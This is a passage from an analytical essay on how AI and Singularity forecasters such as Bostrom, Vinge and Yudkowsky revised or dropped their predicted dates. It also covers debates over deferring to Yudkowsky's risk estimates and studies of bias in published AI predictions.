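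The postscript also contains evidence for a much higher figure. The Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute had launched that May, aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in great detail. Running the simulation in real time would take 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a hundred times the highest estimate in his original paper. He treated this as a possible upper bound. If the simulation worked, it would prove that a computer that fast was sufficient, though a much slower one might be too.

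He didn't convert the new figure into a date, but his own method can be used to do so. Reaching 2 × 10^19 from the October 2005 record takes about 16 doublings, which would end in 2022 at 12 months each or in 2030 at 18 months each. In 1997 his dates for fast enough hardware had run from 2004 to 2024. Eight years later, either the hardware was already fast enough or it might take until 2030.

Bostrom had learned about a more demanding way to imitate a brain, so the late end of his range became more uncertain, while the early end had already passed. Learning more usually lets a forecaster narrow the range. He also reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. That should have made a reader less confident in the software half of the forecast, but he did not change his guess that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012.

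The postscript also said that molecular nanotechnology had "begun to pick up steam", with more funding and attention, and that its mature form could make uploading possible. The increase in funding and attention had the same weakness as evidence as the funding news that had influenced Yudkowsky's forecast in 2000.

Yudkowsky had widened his private guess from 2008–2015 to 2005–2020 to allow for error, not in response to news. The Singularity did not arrive even within the wider range. How serious this error was depends on how confident he had been. He said only that arrival outside the range didn't seem "very likely", which could mean a chance of 5 percent or 30.

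People can also misread a widened range. The writer Kevin Kelly listed Yudkowsky's prediction as 2005, which was the earliest date in the range and fell outside his real guess. Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the misreading, because 2005 had also been his preferred target. In another early statement, he denied projecting a date for the Singularity. He said he would like it to happen in 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of achieving with $100 million a year, and that the Singularity Institute would like to finish in about 2008. But in his reply to Fehlinger, he gave 2008 as the date he expected. Someone who uses the same year as both a target and a forecast can call it a target if the forecast fails, and readers can't easily tell which one he meant.

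### Explaining what the claim meant

In his last postscript, dated March 2008, Bostrom clarified his abstract, which says the paper "outlines the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive in the first third of the century. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that someone could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent, but he still thought people should take the possibility seriously.

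The wording supports him, since lawyers present a case without saying how likely they think it is to be true. Each step in the paper could also be likely without making the conclusion likely. Bostrom called it likely that the hardware would exist by 2025 and "not implausible" that neuroscientists would learn enough within fifteen years, and he predicted that superintelligence would follow human-level AI fairly soon. If these steps had probabilities of 80, 60 and 90 percent, the chance of all three happening would be only 43 percent.

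Bostrom presented most of these conclusions as his own. His paper answers objections, for example by explaining why AI's past failures don't count against its future, but has no section setting out the opposing case. An ordinary reader would probably conclude that he expected superintelligence by 2033. The abstract appeared in two journals, in 1998 and 2006, before he corrected that impression.

The figure Bostrom gave in 2008 doesn't show what he believed in 1997, because a forecaster's probability that superintelligence will arrive by a fixed date should fall a little as years pass without it. With the constant yearly chance used in the examples of lead time, someone who gave superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving between 1998 and 2033 would lower that to 39 percent if it hadn't arrived after ten years. Someone who began at 62 percent would reach 50 by 2008 without changing their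 mind about anything. The effect was probably smaller for Bostrom, since he never thought superintelligence was likely to arrive in the first few of those years.

Overall, it is fairer to call the postscript a clarification than a retraction, because he gave up no step in his argument, although by 2008 it left only four years for the neuroscience. The postscript also added a probability, which the paper should have included from the start.

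In 2025 Bostrom remarked that he could not rule out superintelligence within a year or two. This is compatible with his earlier estimate of less than 50 percent by 2033. For example, someone could put the chance of arrival at 5 percent by 2027, which is too large to rule out, and at 40 percent by 2033. The remark shows that he now took very early dates seriously, but he gave no central estimate, so we can't tell from it how far his forecast had moved.

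In *The Technological Singularity*, his July 2010 notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) recalled saying that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. When friends asked whether it was on schedule, he replied that he still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future, in the same range of years.

He could reasonably keep the range at that stage. If "surprised" meant a 5 percent chance at each end, with the other 90 percent spread evenly over the 25 years between, then in 2010, after five of those years had passed, about 94 percent of the remaining probability was still before 2030. The same reasoning becomes harder to accept near the end of the range. At the start of 2026, it would still put 74 percent of the remaining probability into the last four years. What AI systems can now do might be a reason to believe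 that, but a range chosen in 1993 is not.

Vinge's forecast also carries the condition "non-catastrophic". If a war or other disaster stopped technological progress, the Singularity could fail to arrive by 2030 without showing that he was wrong. He stated this condition twenty years before the range ended, so it was not a late excuse. But it limits the forecast to worlds in which no disaster happens first, whereas the argument over nanotechnology was mainly about how likely such worlds were.

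He had also changed his list of possible routes to the Singularity. He no longer listed biological improvement of the brain separately, and wrote that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. He added "Digital Gaia", in which networked sensors and processors spread through the environment until the system as a whole becomes superhuman. He thought it a credible path by 2010. The other three routes were much as before.

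Vinge considered the variety of possible routes one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity would happen. If four routes each have an independent 30 percent chance of success by 2030, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. But his routes all depend on computers continuing to improve, and a problem that stopped one might well stop the others. If all four were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance would still be 30 percent. Most of his evidence that the schedule was holding also concerned hardware, although he added that computer models and Bayesian statistics had "taken over the sciences".

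A longer list of routes also makes it harder to tell whether the forecast has come true. A machine that outperforms every human researcher would be fairly easy to recognise, but people could argue endlessly about whether humans and the Internet together already form a superhuman intelligence, especially since Vinge saw radical intellectual change in that combination in 2010.

### Declining to give a date

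Yudkowsky eventually became much less willing to name years. On his personal website, he writes that people can expect technology to exceed human intelligence "very shortly – on a historical scale, that is". Human beings have been the most intelligent things on Earth for tens of thousands of years, so on that scale even two centuries would be short. In the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he spoke of working to "an unknown deadline". He still believed that safety work had to be finished by some deadline, but he no longer said when it would be.

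His own project seems to have changed course in late 2002, when, as he recalled in 2008, he realised he had to say he was not ready to write code. Until then, the Singularity Institute had intended to begin coding as soon as it had the money. A project can't have a believable finishing date if its leader doesn't know what he needs to learn before starting. So he gave up the target because he had discovered how little he knew, which didn't require a new estimate of when somebody else might build an AI.

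He thought he should have stopped much sooner. By his account, he admitted his error in small steps, first allowing a 10 percent chance that he was wrong and then 20 percent. No single step was large enough to make him rethink the plan, and each time he found a new justification for continuing. Moving a date by a few years can have the same effect, because the forecaster responds to the evidence without having to ask whether the method that produced the date is any good.

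In 2021 Yudkowsky criticized the method of predicting AI from the computing power of the brain, in an imaginary conversation with Moravec. The fictional Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky accepts that Moravec was nearly right about when the hardware would exist, but calls the argument for strong AI in 2010 completely broken. He says that an event like the invention of AI has many causes, and knowing one precisely doesn't tell you when the rest will be in place.

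This criticism explains well why such calculations seem more reliable than they are. They contain nothing that could reveal an error about software. The criticism also applies to Yudkowsky's reply to Fehlinger, in which he lowered the estimate of the computing power the brain requires and moved the date earlier.

He doesn't claim to know that the predicted date is wrong. His character tells Moravec that strong AI could still arrive around 2010, since a bad argument for a date isn't evidence against that date. This position is consistent with his reply to Aaronson, but it gives a government or donor little to plan with. Someone who has shown that a method doesn't work can still give a wide range of dates with probabilities, as Ord does.

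### Whether Yudkowsky withdrew the nanotechnology date

His statements about AI don't settle what happened to the other half of the race. Early in 2001, Yudkowsky still thought everything depended on AI coming first. He wrote that he could see no way of developing nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war, and gave a formula for humanity's chance of survival:

P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly).

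The formula has no term for surviving nanotechnology, because he took that chance to be zero. It also shows why the date mattered so much. If Friendly AI is possible and nanotechnology is close, a hurried project might have a 50 percent chance of coming first and a 20 percent chance of getting Friendliness right, which gives a 10 percent overall chance of success. A careful project might have a 20 percent chance of coming first and a 40 percent chance of getting it right, which gives 8 percent, so hurrying is slightly better.

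If nanotechnology is fifty years further away, both projects are almost certain to finish before it arrives. The hurried project then has a 20 percent chance of saving everyone, and the careful one has a 40 percent chance. With these figures, correcting the date alone reverses the advice, even for someone who still believes that nanotechnology would kill everyone.

It is unclear when Yudkowsky corrected his date for nanotechnology. In January 2001 he said that nanotechnology was moving faster than he expected, and the note on the plan doesn't mention its date. In *Raised in Technophilia*, written in September 2008, a little over a year before 2010, he regretted having decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" to beat nanotechnology, but he neither repeated the old date nor withdrew it. He faulted himself for failing to reconsider his earlier views when he noticed that nanotechnology might cause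 human extinction.

The forecast of 2010 set the deadline in his plan, but he was in a hurry before he had the forecast. He admits in the post that racing ahead on AI was what he had "been originally planning to do" and that nanotechnology merely gave him a different reason. He dates his alarm to 1997 or 1998, when other technophiles were claiming that defence against nanotechnology would be easy. By then he had told the Extropians that reaching the Singularity as fast as possible was the interim meaning of life.

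Readers of the post discussed the order of arrival more openly than he did. One of them, Tim Tyler, expected AI to arrive before much nanotechnology, because he thought a mind needs very few kinds of component and a body needs many. If Tyler was right, people could wait to deal with the danger from nanotechnology until they had an AI to help, and the original case for hurrying no longer held.

The closest thing to a withdrawal is a notice on Yudkowsky's website, where he tells visitors to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happens to have his name, and says he does not share that person's opinions. In another version of the notice, he called material from 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The notice certainly covers the 2010 date for nanotechnology and the 2021 and 2008 dates for the Singularity.

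Yudkowsky's notice rejects all of his early opinions, so it doesn't show which ones he changed his mind about. He still holds some of the central ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The notice therefore works better as a warning against quoting his early work than as a list of corrections. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* counts the early forecasts as part of his record anyway.

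None of these statements includes both an explicit admission that the nanotechnology forecast was wrong and an explanation of why, though he may have given both elsewhere in his extensive writing. He did clearly withdraw the plan based on the forecast, because of the danger of AI.

### Revisions that others can follow

Some later forecasters publish each revised estimate along with their reasons for the change. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, updated its members' dates for an automated coder, an AI that could take over the programming work at an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. During 2025, when progress seemed slower, Kokotajlo had come to expect later dates.

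Advocates now revise their dates in both directions, which is healthier than always moving them the same way. Forecasters who can predict that they will be more confident of an early arrival next year already have a reason to be more confident today. Over eight years, Good postponed his date for the ultraintelligent machine by fifteen years, while Yudkowsky, as Fehlinger remembered it, only ever moved his date for the Singularity earlier. In each case, it would have been worth asking why the surprises all seemed to point the same way.

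This test applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, and medians can behave differently. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, a median that is 20 years away will still be 20 years away after five years without an arrival. By then, the probability of arrival by the original median date has fallen from 50 percent to about 40 percent. There was also a 16 percent chance that the technology would arrive during those five years, which would have raised the probability to 100 percent. Weighted by their likelihood, the two possibilities average to the original 50 percent.

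A median forecast that slips by a year every year isn't enough to show that the forecaster is thinking wishfully. A median that moves earlier is more informative, because time passing without an arrival can't cause that by itself. To move theirs earlier, Kokotajlo and Lifland must have given more weight to something they had learned or changed how they interpreted it. They publish their reasoning, so other people can dispute it.

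People who update their forecasts often can overreact to a good or bad few months. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year between one update and the next, a large change for an event then less than four years away. But the old and new figures have dates attached and refer to the same defined event, so readers can compare them, which they can't do with Yudkowsky's "unknown deadline" or Bostrom's remark that a year or two was not out of the question.

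## Whether the failed dates count against later warnings

Yudkowsky's early dates are of more than historical interest because he kept giving warnings. By 2022 he was saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, was almost certain to kill everyone. In June of that year Ben Garfinkel replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give this estimate no more weight than the estimate of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

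### Garfinkel's argument

Garfinkel's clearest examples are two forecasts that had already failed. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. He also expected his own small team to build an AI smarter than humans by about the same year. Garfinkel saw the nanotechnology forecast as a close parallel to the present warning, because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel also knew of no public statement in which Yudkowsky had taken these failures into account.

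The two failed dates together are weaker evidence against later warnings than they seem, because Yudkowsky originally set his date for AI as a target for beating nanotechnology. Someone who expected nanotechnology too early was therefore likely to set too early a date for AI as well.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and he expected a full review of Yudkowsky's predictions to look better. He had not fully read everything he summarized, and he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that he would eventually want to correct something. He also noted that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he finished the nanotechnology essay. One reader compared it to a silly high-school essay that anybody might have written. Garfinkel disagreed, because very few young people conclude that a technology will kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation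 in response and spend years working on it.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that people who develop new ideas nearly always make some bad predictions, whereas cautious researchers have fewer failed predictions partly because they have made few big claims. Ngo would rely on Yudkowsky to help decide which ideas deserve attention, but would not adopt his probabilities. Another commenter thought nobody had been better to listen to on the subject between about 2004 and 2014, but also advised people to shift their probabilities towards Yudkowsky's without accepting his.

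Garfinkel answered that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone a good judge of how likely it is. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have taken it up early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. He thought his readers had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 percent or 99 percent.

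Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, explained why the percentage matters to donors. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. If that is right, preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity is worthwhile in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. If the chance is below 50 percent, the same work keeps more than half its value. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95 percent, at which the work would keep only a twentieth of its value.

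Ngo preferred to divide resources between whole worldviews in proportion to how much the donor trusts each one. This donor would never abandon pandemic work just because one adviser was extremely confident. But the donor would still have to choose the shares, and Shah thought that moving from 10 percent to 20 percent was a big change. Yudkowsky's record is relevant to that choice under either method.

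After the discussion, Garfinkel said that in hindsight he would have either defended his claim about deference properly or dropped it. He had shown that Yudkowsky made some bad forecasts, but not how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's originality and long experience. He would also have explained how he found the examples. Some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and he later wrote down the forecasts that came to mind first. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

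### The forecaster and the danger

A bad record is a reason to give less weight to what someone says. It doesn't make the opposite more likely to be true.

Suppose a reader puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and then learns that Yudkowsky is alarmed. If he warns of 80 percent of real dangers and 20 percent of false ones, the estimate should rise to about 31 percent. If he is equally likely to warn of real and false dangers, it should stay at 10 percent. The failed forecasts are a reason to move from 31 percent back towards 10. They would be a reason to go below 10 only if he warned about harmless technologies more often than dangerous ones.

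The reader's original 10 percent must have another source, though. Yudkowsky's failed predictions are a reason to lower that figure too if it came from people who believed in the risk because they trusted him, but they have little bearing on it if it came from examining the arguments. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage. He still thought the danger might deserve more attention than any other existential risk, and noted that many other experts were very concerned.

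Yudkowsky's old forecast was wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive, but nobody yet knows whether nanotechnology would lead to a war. His present warning is about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, and he gives no date for it, so his failed dates are weak evidence against it. But if he got the dates wrong because he trusts his own theories too much, the same habit could easily affect his other conclusions.

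Extinction warnings are also unusual because nobody would survive to see that one had been right. This is sometimes a good reason not to take much comfort from a failed warning, but it is a poor defence of the nanotechnology forecast, because people would have seen assemblers before any war, and none appeared.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

Two forecasts by one man don't show much about how well people predict AI in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a much larger collection. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

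The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong converted each one to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. For a year given with a 50 percent probability, he used that year. If a forecaster predicted only a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used the date unadjusted. He had to judge what people meant by phrases such as "within thirty years", which could be a range or an end date.

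Converting each prediction to a single year makes the predictions comparable but discards any uncertainty the forecasters expressed. Armstrong's rule turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, so a reader of the converted data would count the prediction as failed after 2017, even though the original range ran until 2030.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. In their later paper, Armstrong and colleagues put the standard deviation at 26 years, after leaving out predictions beyond 2100. Whenever human-level AI arrives, the typical error of these predictions (the root mean square) must be at least that large, because no single date can be close to all of them. This spread is stronger evidence of unreliability than any one failed forecast.

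Armstrong and Sotala had expected AI predictions to be poor. Experts learn good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day, but people who predict AI may wait decades. They also distinguished hard work from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a known job will take, but mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been unproven since the nineteenth century. If AI needs new insights, even a careful forecaster has little evidence about when it will arrive.

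Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular explanations for bad dates. One, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates were within five years of the expected death. About 10 would fall in that range by chance if the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of the expected death, so the law has little support.

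The other explanation is that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough for the work to seem important but late enough for them to retire before anyone can prove them wrong. The data fit this explanation better. In the group that Armstrong and Sotala labelled experts, 21 of 62 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 in the other group. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

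This clustering is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, an honest forecaster will keep predicting that it is the same number of years away. The failed predictions are also a selected group, because only predictions for 2012 or earlier could have failed by 2012. But honest forecasters could each give a different number of years, so the popularity of about twenty still needs explaining.

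### The mistake about experts

The study's most quoted result was that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's. This result rested on a mistake, which Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* with Armstrong and Sotala's agreement. The published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. It had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", which apparently meant either that an expert had given no further reasons or that a non-expert had relied on an expert's opinion. The column marked 62 predictions, the same as the reported number of experts.

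Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each classed at least once as experts and at least once as non-experts, depending on whether they had given reasons. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the result in 2014, two years before Grace published the correction.

Grace's organisation grouped the forecasters by the work they did, and Armstrong compared how far in the future each group expected AI. AGI researchers were trying to build AI with general abilities, while AI researchers worked on other parts of the field.

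| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but they are small. The percentages fit totals of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13 percent for "others" a single prediction.

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also re-analysed the collection in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The researchers removed duplicates, survey averages and predictions that were not really about general AI, then added some missing ones, which left 65. For each prediction, they took the year by which its author thought AI was more likely than not to arrive. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

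The 18-year difference between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of their colleagues matters here because the Singularity Institute's founders belonged to the first, more optimistic group. AGI researchers might have known something their colleagues didn't. But people who think AGI is close are also more likely to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

The re-analysis confirmed that people don't predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait (−0.017). It also found that people predicted similar waits before and after 2000, except for six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being on either side of the median, all six would be shorter only 1.6 percent of the time.

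Professional standing doesn't reliably show which forecaster will be right either. Four leading computer scientists proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, expecting ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues judged that this proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade.

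### Dates that were too late

Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so the only predictions that could have been proven wrong by then were those that were too early. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2040, and nine forecasters predict dates ten years apart, from 2000 to 2080. Their average is exactly right, but by 2026 only the three earliest predictions have failed. Anyone who judged the group by those failures would wrongly conclude that forecasters tend to predict AI too early.

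People can already check forecasts of smaller steps, and many of these gave dates that were too late. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts on AI progress, reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader who skimmed a 2022 survey of AI researchers noticed that the researchers had put several achievements about five years away, including some that ChatGPT managed a few months later and at least one that AI had already managed when the results came out.

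The next such survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the estimate from a year before. If the later estimate is closer to the truth, the earlier one put the date much too late.

People with excellent forecasting records could be wrong in this direction as well. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting events a few months or years ahead. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in one tournament gave AGI only a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070, although nobody had ever tested them over such a long period. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so either he or the superforecasters will probably be badly wrong.

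None of this proves that the late dates for AGI are wrong. Researchers choose benchmark tasks partly because they are easy to score, and AI may improve faster on such tasks than on the rest of human work. But a person who remembers only the failed 2010 predictions would not know that experts can also underestimate the speed of progress.

Forecasts that predict a technology too late are easier to forget than those that predict it too early. Critics can write about an early forecast when its date passes, but when a technology arrives sooner than predicted, people discuss the technology rather than the forecast. Many sceptics also say "not in my lifetime" or give no date at all, so nobody can say exactly when they were wrong.

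### Which forecasts reach the public

Early dates are probably overrepresented among published predictions, even if every forecaster is honest. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People are more likely to write about a belief that will surprise their readers. They also worry more about something they expect in a decade than in a century. And people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it and become its experts.

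The people who record predictions can introduce a bias too. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked only whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collection included the "within 70 years" answers as predictions and left out the others.

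Some of this bias is hard to avoid. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will describe it. The others may not mention AI, so their books contain no prediction. Anders Sandberg, who had worked on active shields against nanotechnology, suspected a similar bias in predictions about technology generally. He thought pessimists often stay silent because they consider a technology impossible or irrelevant, or are too unsure of the date to give one.

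AI Impacts estimated the size of the effect by comparing public statements with surveys, in which people have less reason to say something exciting. Three of the seven surveys had medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than those of statements by similar people, and the other four had about the same medians as the statements. AI Impacts concluded that publicity probably makes the median public date less than a decade too early.

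The 2010 date for nanotechnology would still have been wrong with ten years added, because nobody had built an assembler by 2020. If an AI forecast moved from 2035 to 2042, most of the arguments about urgency would still apply.

### What people used the dates for

People can use a predicted date long before anyone knows whether it is right. Sociologists who study technological expectations have found that promises of early results help a field attract money, recruits and political support. Cynthia Selin found that people used speculative claims about the future to win legitimacy for nanotechnology. She also described how they redefined the word to include nearer-term work, so that they could start to deliver on the promises. The word did come to cover coatings and fine powders, while assemblers still could not be built.

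In his plan, Yudkowsky also used a date to raise money, citing the 2010 deadline as his reason for wanting the first $100,000 soon. The date mattered less to some recruits. Brown, for example, had doubted that nanotechnology would bring doomsday but asked to join anyway.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2019 that funding incentives were distorting people's expectations about AI, and she called the result a scam. A project leader who asks for a lot of money has to claim the project will be worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI can arrive soon. In 2009 Henry Markram predicted that researchers would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union funded his Human Brain Project with 1.3 billion euros, by Taylor's figure, but nobody had produced the simulation by 2019.

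Taylor was also suspicious of claims that a competitor was about to succeed first. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and American companies and the Defense Department responded with large programmes. After the Japanese project disappointed its backers, some American computer scientists said privately that their colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more government money. It sounded similar to Taylor when people said they had to build AGI before a less careful group did. Yudkowsky had argued the same way in 2000, with nanotechnology as the competitor.

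Several readers objected that researchers often had an incentive to predict late dates instead. Researchers who remembered how funding had collapsed after earlier bursts of enthusiasm feared another collapse, so many of them thought it more respectable to say that AGI was far off. Some of the best-known people in the field were saying so at the time. One reader thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about a bias towards late dates, and disliked her use of "scam" for reasoning that might be sincere but biased. Taylor replied that she didn't mean most people were consciously lying, and that she thought most of the deception was hidden from the people doing it.

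About six years later, a commenter who had shared some of Taylor's scepticism admitted badly underestimating AI's practical effects and wrote that the enthusiasts of 2019 had been "directionally correct" whatever their incentives. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but people with that motive can still be right.

Some people who want others to take AI risk seriously think it is a mistake to emphasize dates at all. A contributor to the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* argued that dates create panic and lead people to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the evidence. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027*, one critic thought the title would attract attention at first but damage its credibility once 2027 came. Predicting early dates can help a movement grow, but if the predictions fail, its next warning will probably get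 less attention.

### Motive and honest error

A predicted date that is wrong and useful to its author could be a lie, wishful thinking or an ordinary mistake. The error alone isn't enough to tell which, but other evidence can help.

Yudkowsky does not appear to have given donors a different date from the one he gave friends, as a liar would have reason to do. In 2001 he gave a fellow mailing list member much the same date as the Singularity Institute was publishing. The public range was wider than his private one, although a fundraiser would normally want to sound more certain in public.

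Yudkowsky's conduct suggests that he was sincere, since people who believe a date will usually make sacrifices because of it. He spent years on the project. He also chose dates early enough that he could be proved wrong by the time he was about thirty, when a prediction of twenty or more years would have been much safer. In late 2002 he concluded that he was not ready to write the AI's code, which made the project harder to win support for.

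Wishful thinking is harder to rule out, because a sincere person can fall into it. One test is whether people with nothing to gain make the same mistake. Yudkowsky believed Drexler was by then estimating roughly 2013, only slightly later than his own date, but Drexler also wanted people to take nanotechnology seriously. Gubrud, who studied the military dangers and didn't need an early date for his argument, thought nobody was even close.

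Another test is how a forecaster weighs evidence for earlier and later dates. Yudkowsky moved his date for nanotechnology earlier because of laboratory results and funding announcements, but gave little weight to the trend that pointed to 2035. This could be an honest misjudgement about which evidence mattered, or he could have been looking for reasons to hurry. He was in a hurry before he began to worry about nanotechnology, so the early date supported what he already wanted to do.

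Forecasters can make such questions easier to answer by saying in advance what evidence would move their date later, or by betting on the date. In a long discussion under Taylor's essay, one reader suggested that forecasters who think their reasons are too dangerous to publish could still publish their probabilities and say roughly how much these depend on reasoning they won't share. Outsiders could then check the probabilities against events, though they still couldn't examine the reasons.
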